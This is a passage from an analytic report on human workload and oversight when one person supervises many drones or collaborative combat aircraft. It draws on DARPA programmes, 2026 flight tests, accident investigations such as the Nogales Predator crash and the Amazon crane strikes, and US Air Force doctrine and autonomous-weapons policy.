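Taranta and colleagues say that the roles reflect how much responsibility one person could handle without overload. At Fort Campbell, the four people who filled the first four roles worked alongside eight or nine field-support staff and a network engineer. The 174 robots therefore had one operator but a team of 13 or 14 people, or about 13 robots per person. The ratio of 174 to one describes how many robots one person can direct through the software, but 13 to one is a better guide to how many people an army would have to send.

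Taranta and colleagues expect the need for field support to shrink as the technology matures, and one of their partners demonstrated a trailer that stored, charged and launched drones automatically. But even with better batteries, someone would still have to diagnose faults, and giving that job to the operator would add the kind of work that overloaded commander B.

The Northrop Grumman robots also did less than the ratio suggests. Errors in sensing and navigation kept the ground robots from entering buildings reliably, so the team mostly took part in the mission's opening phase, a search of the town. The robots stood idle when they could not carry out the available tactics. The team reported no measurements of the operator's workload.

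The two Raytheon commanders shared command on the last shift, with A taking the west side of the team's area and B the east. A felt that this lowered their workload, and none of the estimates from A's sensors reached overload. But B, who wore no sensors, felt busier because the two had to talk more and work out which of them had caused events near the boundary. Network failures also left A waiting for part of the shift, so A's low estimates were not due only to sharing command.

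### Out of contact: the CODE programme

The OFFSET commanders needed a working network to do their work. DARPA's earlier CODE programme (Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment) tested larger aircraft that could keep operating without one. In November 2026, Grosvenor and colleagues still cited both CODE and the OFFSET workload study when arguing for having one person supervise a team of aircraft.

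According to DARPA's *CODE*, the aim was to replace several operators per aircraft with one mission commander, who would approve or reject the aircraft's proposed actions. In an example of how this might work, from DARPA's *CODE Takes Next Steps toward More Sophisticated, Resilient, and Collaborative Unmanned Air* (2016), the commander circles some aircraft on the display, says "This is Group 1", circles an area and tells the group to search it. The software divides the search among those aircraft and gives their old tasks to the rest of the team. Rules set before the mission determine whether the software then waits for approval or acts at once.

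DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) reports tests at Yuma Proving Ground in Arizona in which up to six real aircraft and 24 simulated ones worked together against simulated air defences. A commander supervised them at first. When communications failed, the aircraft continued to pursue the mission's aims without human direction. In the final demonstration in February 2019, six real aircraft and up to 14 simulated ones completed their objectives without communications or satellite navigation, according to DARPA (2019). Before CODE, an aircraft that lost contact would fall back on its last programmed mission, but aircraft using CODE could share information and respond together to new threats.

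The real aircraft had about a tenth of the speed and performance of those DARPA had in mind. A "mission team" followed the final demonstration from an operations centre. DARPA's accounts give no figures for workload or situational awareness, so they are better evidence about the software than about the person supervising it.

A commander who loses contact with the aircraft cannot see them or send them orders, so the commander has almost no work to do for them and can influence them only through the goals and rules set beforehand. When the link returns, the commander has to find out where each aircraft is, what it has done and whether the plan still makes sense. Commander B had to do much the same at Fort Campbell when the estimates were at their highest.

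## Fighter pilots directing uncrewed aircraft: flight tests and official accounts

A fighter pilot may have to find out what has happened to a scattered fleet while flying a jet, whereas commander B had to do this from a room on the ground. The US Air Force plans to have fighter pilots direct collaborative combat aircraft (CCAs), which are uncrewed jets designed for this role. It has ordered two types, the FQ-42 Vengeance from General Atomics and the FQ-44 Fury from Anduril, and wants at least 500 CCAs by 2032, according to *Pilots ‘Risk Drowning In Data’ When Controlling Future CCA Drones* (Trevithick, 2026). The prototypes have a Y in front of their names, as in YFQ-44A.

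A fighter pilot has less attention to give to other aircraft than an operator on the ground, because flying takes up some of it. In the earlier fan-out example, each aircraft needed 20 seconds of attention in every 140, and an operator who should be busy no more than 70% of the time could supervise four. If flying the fighter takes half of the pilot's time, the same 70% limit leaves 20% for supervision, or 28 seconds in every 140, which is enough for one uncrewed aircraft. To supervise three, the pilot could spend only about 9 seconds on each, and to supervise eight, only 3.5 seconds.

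The 50% is a made-up figure, and the real share changes from minute to minute. A pilot flying in cloud close to another aircraft may have no attention to spare, so the uncrewed aircraft have to wait. They may also need help at that moment, because the same bad weather or radio trouble affects them.

### From the air operations centre to the aircraft

An order to a CCA can pass through several people. The air operations centre, a headquarters that plans air missions across a region, assigns tasks to flying units. Battle managers, who follow the wider air picture from the ground or from a control aircraft, tell crews about changes during the mission. The fighter pilot turns the task into orders for the CCA, whose onboard software determines how to carry them out.

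The person directing the aircraft can also be on the ground. Military Times (2026) reports that a YFQ-42A carried out commands from a ground operator for more than four hours on its first semi-autonomous mission. Trevithick adds that the Air Force, Navy and Marine Corps want their operators to be able to hand control of drones to one another across the services. A pilot could then take over an aircraft mid-mission without having seen what it was doing before, much like the operators in NASA Langley's plan who take over a faulty aircraft.

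In its 2025 DASH experiments, the Air Force automated part of the work higher up this chain with software that proposed courses of action to battle managers. Such software could save battle managers from drafting options, though they would still have to judge them, and it could make more work for pilots. If battle managers changed a plan every two minutes instead of every ten, pilots would have five times as many changes to read and turn into orders. Experiments with battle managers therefore cannot show how a pilot's workload would change, especially since battle managers do not also have to fly a fighter.

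### What the pilot orders and what the aircraft decides

Several tests have used the MQ-20 Avenger, an older General Atomics jet drone, as a stand-in for a CCA. In February 2026, an F-22 pilot told an MQ-20 to perform manoeuvres, change its waypoints, patrol an area and respond to simulated threats. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and USAF Demonstrate Manned-Unmanned Teaming With F-22 and MQ-20* describes onboard software that could use the drone's sensors to make independent decisions while carrying out the pilot's commands.

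These orders leave different amounts of work to the pilot. To order a patrol, the pilot chooses an area, and the software can choose each turn and correct for the wind. To move a waypoint, the pilot has to look at the map, decide where the aircraft should go next, enter the change and perhaps move the waypoint again a minute later. If either order takes 10 seconds, a pilot who gives each of three aircraft a new patrol area every ten minutes spends 5% of the time on orders, while one who moves a waypoint for each of them every minute spends 50%.

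Like the plays described earlier, a patrol order reduces the time a pilot spends giving orders, but the pilot still has to know whether the aircraft is doing what they meant. Military Times describes the aim as letting pilots delegate tactical tasks while keeping command authority. Pilots can use that authority only if they notice a problem soon enough to step in, so they may have to use the time saved to monitor the aircraft.

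### A tablet in the cockpit

Pilots in these tests have mostly given their orders on a tablet. Lockheed Martin (2025) described an F-22 test as a breakthrough in which the pilot of a single-seat fighter could command drones through "simple and intuitive interfaces". TWZ's *F-22 Pilot Controls MQ-20 Drone From The Cockpit In Mock Combat Mission* quotes a less positive view from Michael Atwood, a General Atomics vice president who had flown in a jet with such a tablet. He found it "really hard to fly the airplane", let alone operate its weapons and keep track of where the drone was and what it would do next.

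Atwood's account is one person's impression of an early design, but it deserves some weight because General Atomics sells drones for this role and has little to gain from making them sound hard to control. John Clark, then head of Lockheed Martin's Skunk Works division, also had doubts. He said people in the Air Force generally agreed that a touchscreen might be the fastest way to start experimenting, but "may not be the end state".

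A touchscreen takes the pilot's eyes and one hand away from flying. Spoken orders would free both, but the pilot also has to listen and talk on the radio. The wildfire pilots described earlier had trouble hearing the air boss while they rerouted an aircraft. Shillig and colleagues suggest that spoken orders may also make it harder to remember where a drone is, because assigning a task by touch makes pilots look at the drone's place on the map. They recommend testing voice against touch, and also having drones announce their arrival aloud.

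The number of seats also matters, because someone in the back seat can direct drones while the pilot in front flies. TWZ shows a touchscreen in the back seat of an L-39, a light jet that Skunk Works used to control drones in an earlier test. The F-22, which the Air Force has chosen as the first fighter to direct CCAs, has only one seat, so its pilot must do both.

### The flight tests of 2026

Headlines can make these tests sound more alike than they were. The Aviationist's *F-35 Lightning II Takes Control of MQ-20 Avenger During Autonomy Testing* (2026) covers a spring test with the MQ-20 in the air and the F-35 on the ground. General Atomics' *GA-ASI and U.S. Air Force Demonstrate Advanced Manned-Unmanned Teaming* (2026) reports that the pilot sent commands from a cockpit tablet through a satellite link. The drone manoeuvred, changed its waypoints and sent back the tracks of other aircraft.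 Autonodyne, which makes the tablet software, announced in June that the flight lasted three and a half hours.

The test showed that the tablet, the satellite link and the drone's software worked together. The pilot was not flying, so the test could not show whether a pilot can direct a drone while flying.

D'Urso (2026) points out in *F-22 Controls Collaborative Combat Aircraft In Flight For The First Time* that crewed fighters flew beside both types of CCA over the summer but did not control them. Then, in early October, an F-22 pilot directed one YFQ-44A in flight. According to Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, the pilot gave what the Air Force called high-level directives, and the drone's software interpreted them and carried out manoeuvres and simulated combat tasks.

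The table lists tests in which someone in a crewed aircraft directed uncrewed ones.

| Test | Person giving the orders | Uncrewed aircraft directed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | F-22 pilot in flight | 1 MQ-20 |
| February 2026 | F-22 pilot | 1 MQ-20 |
| Spring 2026 | F-35 pilot on the ground | 1 MQ-20 |
| University of Iowa, reported in May 2026 | Someone aboard a lead aircraft | 2 CCA stand-ins |
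| Early October 2026 | F-22 pilot in flight | 1 YFQ-44A |

In November, the American company Shield AI announced that its Hivemind software had flown several CCAs in formation on 26 October, as Comoglio (2026) reports in *Shield AI Hivemind Flies Multiple Air Force CCAs in Formation*. Stassis (2026), in *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*, also credits Hivemind with the flight.

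Software of this kind could make a pilot's job much easier. If the aircraft keep their own spacing, a pilot can move the whole formation with one order, so the effort no longer grows with the number of aircraft. But the pilot still has to deal individually with any aircraft that has a fault or drops out. A successful formation flight is evidence of how well the aircraft coordinate, but it does not establish how many one pilot could supervise.

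In early December, four CCAs, two of each type, flew from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed aircraft. Aviation Week's *USAF Autonomous Fighters Undergoing Biggest Test Yet* calls it part of their largest evaluations to date. Lieutenant Colonel Lyndon Bartlett, who helps run the Air Force unit preparing CCAs for service, had said in September that the exercise would be small but would help build trust in the aircraft and check basics such as whether the radio and the pilot's buttons worked (Trevithick and Altman, 2026, *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*).

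Trust affects workload as well as morale. In the OFFSET exercise, commander A had to choose drones one by one when the software could not reliably choose the right ones. A pilot who does not trust a CCA to hold its position will keep checking it, even if it needs few orders.

Several fighters could share the four uncrewed aircraft in an exercise, so one pilot may not direct all four. Trevithick and Altman think crewed chase planes must have accompanied the CCAs to Florida, because US aviation rules tightly restrict where uncrewed aircraft can fly. A count of the people needed for these flights would include the chase plane crews as well as the pilot giving the orders.

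### Three to eight aircraft per fighter

Trevithick reports that past proposals ranged from three to eight CCAs per crewed fighter, and that it is not entirely clear how many the Air Force now expects one person to manage. The F-22 pilot directed only one uncrewed aircraft in October.

On 1 December 2026, Lieutenant General Luke Cropsey, a senior official in the Air Force's acquisition office, warned a conference audience about connecting CCAs and their sensors: "We risk drowning people in the data once we get it all connected." Cropsey also said that a massive mental load was already overwhelming operators, but that remark was about military operators in general.

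Cropsey gave no workload figures and did not say how many aircraft would be too many. The warning is still informative because it came from the office responsible for buying the aircraft, which has reason to present the programme as going well. It shows that a senior official considers the problem unsolved, but not that three aircraft are too many or that better software could not make eight manageable.

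Cropsey proposed making the pilot's decisions simple and largely intuitive, as a phone hides complex electronics behind an easy screen. This could reduce workload, but the designers would have to decide what to leave out. On the coast, a simple screen might show only the software's best plan and a button to approve it. The operator could approve the plan in two seconds without learning that aircraft 2 had just photographed a life raft. A pilot would need a display that shows the few details that could change the decision, which is harder to design than one that just shows less.

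The ratios are also ambiguous. "Three per fighter" could describe how many CCAs the Air Force buys, how many fly on a mission, or how many one pilot directs at once. Suppose four single-seat fighters fly with twelve CCAs, and each pilot directs three. If two fighters turn back and the CCAs stay, the remaining pilots direct six each. If the flight leader instead directs all twelve, the ratio is still three to one, but the other pilots direct none. In a two-seat fighter, the same ratio could mean less work for each person.

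Earlier experiments cannot confirm a limit for fighter pilots, because the participants sat at ground stations and did not have to fly an aircraft of their own. The NASA drone pilots found three aircraft about the most they could comfortably manage, while the Wing pilots supervised an average of 76.

### What researchers have measured

The eye-tracking study by Shillig and colleagues comes closer because its participants were military helicopter pilots in a simulated cockpit. They used touchscreens to order drones to fly to a location, search or attack. Each pilot started with one drone and ended with seven.

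The median time to find a named drone was 0.48 seconds with two drones, 0.75 with six and 0.67 with seven. Shillig and colleagues had expected pilots to keep track of five to seven objects, but concluded from the slower responses beyond two drones that pilots' capacity was much lower. However, the differences were not significant, and the median did not rise steadily as drones were added.

The results are harder to interpret because pilots always started with few drones, so they had the least practice when the job was easiest. Shillig and colleagues attribute some very slow responses with two drones to insufficient training, and say the change from two drones to three would have been significant without them. That is possible, but excluding slow responses after seeing the results makes it easier to find a difference.

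They also found that response times varied more with six or seven drones than with three, and took this as a sign of declining awareness. The standard deviation rose from 0.23 seconds with three drones to 0.75 seconds with six. It was also high with two drones, at 0.66 seconds, again because of the slow early responses.

Even with seven drones, pilots found the right one in about a second on average. That delay is probably harmless unless it is a sign that a pilot has lost track of where the drones are and would also be slow to notice one heading the wrong way. The experiment did not test for this.

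The session was part of the pilots' training for a larger set of experiments in which they would fly full missions. The pilots did not have to fly during the session, so it measured how well they could keep track of drones with their full attention, and did not measure workload.

The French Rafale study described earlier did combine flying with the use of a drone. Participants reported a fairly high workload without automated help, even with only one drone. This suggests that they had limited capacity for more, but Paul and colleagues would have needed a comparable mission without a drone to find out how much of the workload came from it.

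In University of Iowa flights, one lead aircraft commanded two CCA stand-ins from a tablet, according to a Lockheed Martin summary published by the University of Iowa Operator Performance Laboratory (2026). The stand-ins launched, patrolled, responded to virtual threats and returned under autonomous control. Lockheed Martin says the test shows how autonomy can cut pilot workload, but this is hard to judge because the same comparison is missing and the summary gives no measurements.

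Whether that is true depends on the comparison. Directing two autonomous drones is almost certainly less work than steering two by hand, but probably more work than flying with no drones. The exception would be if the drones took over something the pilot would otherwise do, such as searching part of the sky. Pilots who now fly without drones would want the second comparison.

### What would support a ratio

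A successful demonstration can show that the equipment works and that a particular pilot could direct a particular drone on that day, but not how close the pilot was to overload, since a pilot with no attention to spare may still complete the planned tasks. The organisers also choose the tasks and the time, and can prepare the pilot for what will happen.

The testers may have more evidence than they have announced. Stassis reports that the Air Force plans to use data from the October flight to guide software and further tests. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Air Force advances human-machine teaming with autonomous collaborative platforms* makes a similar statement about an earlier flight. Outsiders cannot use such data to judge how many drones one pilot can direct until someone publishes the pilots' workload, what they knew about their drones and how well they flew.

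Much of this work could take place in simulators, where Cropsey wants the Air Force to make its mistakes before putting people at risk. Pilots could fly similar missions with no drones, then with one, three, five and eight, in varying order so that practice does not favour the larger groups. Researchers would measure how accurately the pilots flew, how many radio calls they missed, how long they were overloaded and whether they knew what each drone was doing. Some missions should include faults in the pilot's own aircraft and a drone at the same time. A pilot who can direct eight drones on a quiet patrol might manage only two while dealing with both faults, so the other six would have to be able to operate without the pilot's direction.

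## What accidents and operating records show about oversight

In the 2000s, the US Air Force had single pilots control four Predators at once, relying on three of the four needing little direction. Its experience, and the accidents that investigators have examined since, involve real aircraft and problems that were not planned as part of an experiment.

### One pilot and four Predators

In September 2005, testers flew two and then four Predators from one control station over southern Nevada, according to the U.S. Air Force's *Predators fly first four-ship sorties*. The system, called Multi-Aircraft Control, entered service the following March with a mission in support of the war in Iraq. According to *Nellis unit incorporates newest Predator control system* (Dumboski, 2006), the pilot would engage a target with one aircraft while the other three flew near static targets. Four Predators needed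 five people instead of the usual eight because one pilot replaced four, but each aircraft still had its own sensor operator watching its pictures.

The system does not seem to have spread far. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported at one point that the Air Force had a single such console at Creech, its main drone base. In May 2009, General Norton Schwartz, then the Air Force's chief of staff, said that one crew flew one Predator from one control station. Hoffman (2009) reported in Air Force Times that Schwartz called this "a very Neanderthal way of operating".

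It is unclear why the Air Force went back to one aircraft per crew, but an obvious weakness of the earlier design was that several targets could need the pilot's full attention at once. If each of the four targets needs it 10% of the time, independently of the others, two or more will need it at once about 5% of the time. If each needs it 30% of the time, that overlap rises to 35%. A single battle on the ground could increase the overlap further by making several targets active together.

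### A lever with two functions

On 25 April 2006, a Predator B on border patrol crashed near Nogales, Arizona, within 100 yards of a house. Nobody was hurt. The aircraft belonged to US Customs and Border Protection, and a pilot employed by its manufacturer, General Atomics, was flying it from a ground station with two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally used one and a camera operator used the other.

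One lever had a different function on each console. On the pilot's console, its middle position cut off the engine's fuel. On the camera operator's console, the same position locked the camera's iris, so the lever usually stayed there.

When the first console froze, the pilot moved to the second and transferred control to it. He was in a hurry and did not use the checklist, which required him to match the levers before transferring control. The recorded times come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's *Brief of Accident* (2007).

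| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 03:32:57 | Control passes to the second console |
| 03:32:58 | The lever is in the fuel cut-off position |
| 03:33:01 | An engine warning appears on a lower screen |
| 03:35:03 | The ground station loses all data from the aircraft |
| About 03:50 | The aircraft hits the ground |

The pilot saw the aircraft losing height but did not know why. NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007) explains that the second console's main display did not show engine data, because camera operators did not need it. The lower screen showed several warnings without ranking them, and every fault set off the same tone. A technician heard the tone and thought the satellite link had failed.

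The crew thought the second console had also frozen, so they switched off the ground transmitter. This was meant to make the aircraft climb to 15,000 feet and follow a preset route until they could restore contact. But the closed fuel valve had stopped the engine, so the aircraft could only glide, and it soon sank too low for the ground station's radio to reach it. Losing the engine also disabled other backups, because the aircraft had shut down its satellite link and transponder to save its battery. The automatic engine restart needed the satellite link, and air traffic controllers needed the transponder to track the aircraft.

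The NTSB found that the second console had been working, and that the pilot should have been able to restart the engine if he had diagnosed the failure quickly. It gave the probable cause as his failure to use the checklist and the absence of an instructor, which his approval to fly required. It also cited repeated, unresolved console failures, poor maintenance procedures and weak supervision of the programme. The pilot had 519 hours on the older Predator, whose console had no such lever, but only 27 on this type.

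The crash matters for plans that rely on handing aircraft over, such as NASA Langley's, because one mismatched setting stopped the engine even though the same person kept control throughout. The crash does not show how many aircraft a person can supervise, since the pilot had only one. After the accident, designers proposed blocking any transfer while the lever settings did not match. Such a check would protect a hurried pilot better than a checklist, because it does not depend on the pilot remembering to use it.

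### Two delivery drones and one crane

On 1 October 2025, two Amazon delivery drones hit the same construction crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. Ground crews normally scanned the area for obstacles twice a day. NTSB (2025) reports that they saw no obstacles at 06:58. Workers raised the crane between 07:30 and 08:00, and the next scan was not due until about midday. The crane's tip was about 60 metres above the ground, close to the height of the drones' planned route.

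The first drone left at 09:47 and struck the crane at 09:49. The crane operator felt the impact, stopped work and began to assess the damage. The second drone left at 09:56:25, more than seven minutes after the first drone's data had stopped (NTSB, 2025). It flew the same way and hit the crane at 09:58. Both aircraft were substantially damaged and a battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

Seven minutes was probably enough time to hold the second drone, if someone had known that the first had hit something. The NTSB's factual reports do not cover what the person supervising the flights could see, how many drones that person was supervising, or when Amazon learned of the first strike, and they give no probable cause. The second collision could have come from a missed warning, a display that showed no warning, or a procedure that allowed launches to continue after contact with a drone was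 lost.

Amazon paused its Arizona deliveries the day after two of its drones crashed there and planned to resume them a day later, following an internal review (Shepardson, 2025, *NTSB, FAA to probe crashes of two Amazon delivery drones in Arizona*).

### Why one cause can reach a whole fleet

The two drones shared a route and relied on the same obstacle scan, which had a gap. Once the crane stood in the way, the first collision was a strong sign that the second drone was in danger. If the risks had been independent, and each flight had a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting something, the chance that two particular flights would both do so would have been 1 in 10 billion.

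Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and it makes the simultaneous requests described earlier much more likely. Suppose one person supervises 20 drones, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of needing help in any hour. The operator gets one request every 50 hours on average. If the problems are independent, two or more drones need help in the same hour about once in 5,300 hours, and all 20 practically never do.

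Suppose half of each drone's risk of needing help comes from a cause that affects all 20 together. The average is still one request every 50 hours, but about every 2,000 hours, or roughly one working year, all 20 need help at once.

Backup parts on each drone do not solve this problem. Amazon says that no single fault can make its drone lose control, according to *Amazon Prime Air* (2026), a profile by the drone news site DroneXL. A spare flight computer helps if the main one fails, but it does not keep the drone from flying into a crane.

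Drone displays are especially vulnerable to shared errors because hundreds of aircraft follow one plan. At a show in Orlando, Florida, on 21 December 2024, several drones lost control and fell, and one seriously injured a child, according to NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Preliminary Report*. DroneXL (2025) reports that several of the 500 drones had not received a file with essential flight data, and that the whole show was misaligned by 7 degrees. A 7-degree rotation about the display's centre would put a drone 100 metres from the centre about 12 metres out of position. The investigation's findings are preliminary. Nobody could correct hundreds of drones one by one during a show, so the best time to catch such errors is before launch.

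Software can also be a common cause of failure. On 6 April 2026, a YFQ-42A, one of the Air Force's two CCA prototypes, crashed shortly after take-off. General Atomics' *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (2026) attributes the loss to an autopilot that miscalculated the aircraft's weight and centre of gravity. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash*, the company and the Air Force reviewed the crash together and paused flights for six weeks. Because the manufacturer helped establish the cause, the finding is less independent than one from the NTSB. If several aircraft with the same error took off together, one pilot supervising them could have several emergencies within seconds.

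When several aircraft face the same problem, one action can sometimes solve it for all of them. Wing's pilots can pause all departures with one command, and a similar pause after the first strike in Tolleson would have saved the second drone. It would not have helped aircraft already in the air that each needed a different route. The operator also has to recognise the first failure as a warning about the others, which takes understanding and foresight as well as noticing that a drone has disappeared.

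### When nobody refuses

A person with the power to stop an action also needs time to check it and a reason to doubt it. Two mistakes by US Patriot crews during the 2003 invasion of Iraq show what can happen when these are missing. The Patriot is a ground-based missile system whose crews do not direct aircraft, so these cases are relevant only to the power to stop an action.

In March, a battery shot down a British Tornado jet, killing both airmen. The battery's crew had about a minute to decide whether to fire, and they had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. The Tornado's identification transponder had failed, according to the American Forces Press Service (2004), and the system misidentified the jet. US investigators concluded that the crew had followed the rules and fired in "perceived self-defense", and found no negligence.

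In April 2003, a Patriot missile killed the pilot of a US Navy F/A-18. Operators at two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). Having more people approve an action gives little protection if they all rely on the same faulty classification.

Trust and lack of time were only part of the cause. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's later work on keeping Patriot operators alert, describes a complex mix of human and machine failures. Still, the cases show that a formal right to refuse can have no effect in practice. A drone operator with 30 seconds to veto a plan would be in a similar position if the only evidence on the screen came from the software that proposed the plan.

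### The problems that operators caught

Accident reports cannot show how often supervision works, because investigations usually begin after something has gone wrong. The Nogales investigation does include some of the missing cases. A log in the control station listed 16 console failures involving that aircraft in under five months, most of which evidently did not end in a crash. In July 2004, the engine of a very similar aircraft flown by the Coast Guard had also stopped after a change of console, and the crew restarted it.

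If operators catch 99 of 100 serious problems, accident reports will include only the one they missed. Operators who caught one of two problems would leave the same record, despite being much less skilled. Telling the two groups apart requires a count of the problems each resolved.

Accident files also rarely contain a measure of workload. The Nogales pilot said he was in a hurry, which suggests time pressure, but nobody recorded his heart rate or asked him to rate his workload. Investigators cannot reconstruct how much attention the pilot had to spare, even though they can establish the position of a lever to the second.

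### What delivery companies' records can add

Delivery companies make far more flights than any experiment, often with several aircraft per pilot. In December 2021, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) supported Wing's request to raise the limit in Christiansburg, Virginia, from two aircraft per pilot to eight. The FAA's *Finding of No Significant Impact/Record of Decision* covers noise, wildlife and other environmental effects, so it provides no evidence about workload.

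The FAA's *Certificate of Waiver* (2025) allowed one Wing pilot to operate up to 50 drones from late May to the end of August 2025, but only in areas closed to people not taking part. Each drone needed a separate system to end its flight safely if its controls failed. The FAA also required that a failure in one drone not endanger the others. This limits how far a fault can spread, but it would not by itself prevent two working drones from hitting the same crane.

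Neither document gives an incident rate. DroneXL compiles incidents from news reports, videos and public records. Its Amazon list has nine entries from December 2024 to November 2026, ranging from crashes to a parcel dropped in a swimming pool. Four of the five crash entries involve fixed objects: the crane, an apartment building, an internet cable and, according to the customer, a fibre-optic line. A fleet display may not show such obstacles, so an operator could miss them even when watching it closely.

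DroneXL's *Wing* (2026) lists one US crash, in Kemah, Texas, in March 2026. Wing says it has made more than a million deliveries worldwide, while Amazon has announced more than 70,000 flights. Dividing incidents by flights would not give a fair comparison, because the totals cover different places and periods from the incident lists. A 38-kilogram Amazon drone on a roadside is also more likely to make the news than a 6-kilogram Wing drone.

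Official investigations also leave gaps. FLYING reports that the FAA looked into an Amazon drone's collision with an internet cable in Waco, Texas, but the NTSB declined to investigate.

Zipline reports more than 2.3 million flights without an injury or death. If that count is complete and the flights are comparable, the true injury rate is below about 1.3 per million flights, with 95% confidence. This is good evidence about the safety of the whole operation, but that safety depends on the aircraft's design, the routes and the automatic safety systems as well as the people watching.

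Wing says that its individual flights "do not require human interaction" and that its system checks its own health and responds to problems. If so, a long run without accidents could mean that pilots rarely had to prevent one. To find out how much pilots contributed to safety, researchers would need each company's record of when pilots stepped in, how many aircraft they were overseeing at the time, and what would probably have happened otherwise.

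## What air force doctrine and law ask of the person in charge

Someone is responsible for every aircraft, even though outsiders can't tell how often delivery pilots prevent accidents. Air force doctrine sets out which decisions a commander should keep and which to delegate. Weapons policy and aviation rules add conditions for particular kinds of aircraft.

### From centralised control to mission command

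For more than 45 years, US Air Force doctrine was based on "centralized control, decentralized execution". The U.S. Air Force's *Volume 1 Basic Doctrine* (2015) still listed this as a tenet of airpower. The 2021 rewrite changed it to "centralized command, distributed control and decentralized execution", according to the U.S. Air Force's *Air Force rewrites basic doctrine, focuses on mission command, airpower evolution*. The Mitchell Institute's *Applying Centralized Command, Distributed Control, and Decentralized Execution to Modern Air Operations* (2023) calls the change radical because it separates the authority to command from the work of controlling forces.

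In the coastal search, the head of the search service has command, which includes deciding whether to look for the boat and how much risk to accept. The operator has control and moves aircraft between tasks as events unfold. The aircraft handle execution. If the operator's control room loses power, another can take over, provided the head of the service arranged this in advance.

The doctrine has three main justifications. A single commander gives the force unity of effort, so two units don't search the same bay and leave the next one unsearched. Passing control down saves time because the person closest to events doesn't have to wait for an answer. It also lets units continue when an enemy cuts their communication links. In *Mission Command*, the U.S. Air Force expects airmen to be able to "execute missions when isolated from higher-level decision makers".

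Under mission command, a commander explains the purpose of an operation and lets subordinates choose how to achieve it. Mulgund's *Evolving the Command and Control of Airpower* describes it as the philosophy behind the new wording. The U.S. Air Force's later *Command and Control* concentrates on distributed control.

The Mitchell Institute's *Distributed Judgment* (2026) draws on the Battle of Britain and the 1944 Normandy landings to argue that successful air forces share information closely but spread out decision-making. It recommends delegating authority before an operation begins, and finds that air forces still do too little of this.

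### Can software follow a commander's intent?

Mission command relies on subordinates who understand the purpose of their orders, use judgment when circumstances change, and answer for what they do. General Charles Brown, then the Air Force's chief of staff, wrote that leaders "must push decisions to the lowest competent, capable level". Whether the doctrine applies to uncrewed aircraft depends on which decisions their software can make competently.

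An operator can do part of the job by giving an aircraft written goals and limits, such as a search area, a minimum fuel level and a time to return. The software will apply them without getting tired or distracted, and can do so without a radio link, as the aircraft in DARPA's CODE tests did. In GURU, by Grosvenor and colleagues, a separate rules engine can block any action that breaks a hard limit, while a person approves the most important actions and can override the system.

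However, limits cover only situations that someone foresaw. A human crew searching for the fishermen would probably stay over an orange shape among the rocks, even if the plan was to move on, because they know what the search is for. The coastal planning software would have left. Its designers could add life rafts to its scoring, but that would not prepare it for other situations they had not foreseen.

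Language models can interpret a stated purpose more flexibly than a scoring formula can. Grosvenor and colleagues still don't use them for safety decisions, partly because a trained model can produce wrong answers with high confidence in conditions its training didn't cover.

If all the aircraft run the same software, they could also all misinterpret an order in the same way, a common-cause failure. Grosvenor and colleagues point to nuclear plants, where the established defence against such failures is to use different designs. An air force could do the same, but its operators would then have to learn how each version behaves.

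Accountability is the hardest thing to transfer from a pilot to software. A pilot can refuse an unlawful order, and a court can punish a pilot who commits a crime. After a software mistake, engineers can correct every copy of the program. This may prevent a repeat more reliably than punishment does, but it doesn't settle who should have prevented the first mistake.

The doctrine therefore suits software best for tasks such as finishing a search pattern, where the purpose is unlikely to change while the aircraft is out of contact, and least when a new fact could make the original order wrong.

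### When commanders can see everything

Good communications create the opposite risk that a commander who can see every aircraft may try to direct them all. The Air Force's publication on mission command concedes that recent decades "typified centralization at all levels", as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Decentralize and Conquer* reports. The Mitchell Institute (2024) warns that relying too heavily on central control could lead to paralysis, misunderstood intent and a lack of initiative.

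Intervention by senior officers also adds to the operator's workload. If an officer calls every five minutes and each call lasts 30 seconds, the calls take 10% of the operator's time. The officer may order one aircraft to look at something without knowing what the others are doing, and the operator then has to repair the plan. Operators who get used to asking permission may hesitate when the link fails and they have to decide alone.

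Central control is sometimes justified for a few specific decisions. A strike near a border, for example, could start a wider war, and the operator may not know enough about the politics to judge that risk. A commander can keep such decisions without directing every turn an aircraft makes.

### The rules for weapons

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which the Department of Defense first issued in 2012. The 2023 edition, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive excludes unarmed aircraft, so it would not cover a drone that only searches or carries sensors.

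The directive separates weapons by what they can do after someone activates them.

| Type of weapon | Who selects the target | What the operator can do |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | The operator | Choose individual targets or a specific group |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon | Step in and stop an attack |
| Other autonomous | The weapon | Nothing further is necessary after activation |

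Supervising a semi-autonomous weapon is much like management by consent, and supervising an operator-supervised one is much like management by exception. Under the directive, "judgment" can therefore mean deciding beforehand where, when and against what a weapon may act, rather than having to approve each attack. The weapon must finish its attack within a time and area that match the commander's and operator's intentions. If it can't, it must stop or request further input.

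One decision can also cover several targets. The directive counts a particular flight of enemy aircraft as a specific group, but does not count all aircraft of a certain model as one. An operator could therefore use one decision to approve an attack on four jets flying together, but could not use the same procedure to approve attacks on that type of jet wherever it appears.

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before they enter service. Some operator-supervised defensive weapons are exempt, including those that protect uncrewed vehicles by attacking equipment rather than people. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the review in urgent cases. The Institute for Law & AI lists a policy on autonomous weapons waivers among the notable provisions of the defence act for fiscal 2026.

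The directive's requirements for displays address several problems that appeared in the experiments. Displays must show operators which actions they have to perform, which the system will perform, and what state the system is in. The armed services must also certify that operators have the training to exercise judgment. But the directive sets no maximum number of weapons per operator, no minimum time for a decision and no limit on workload.

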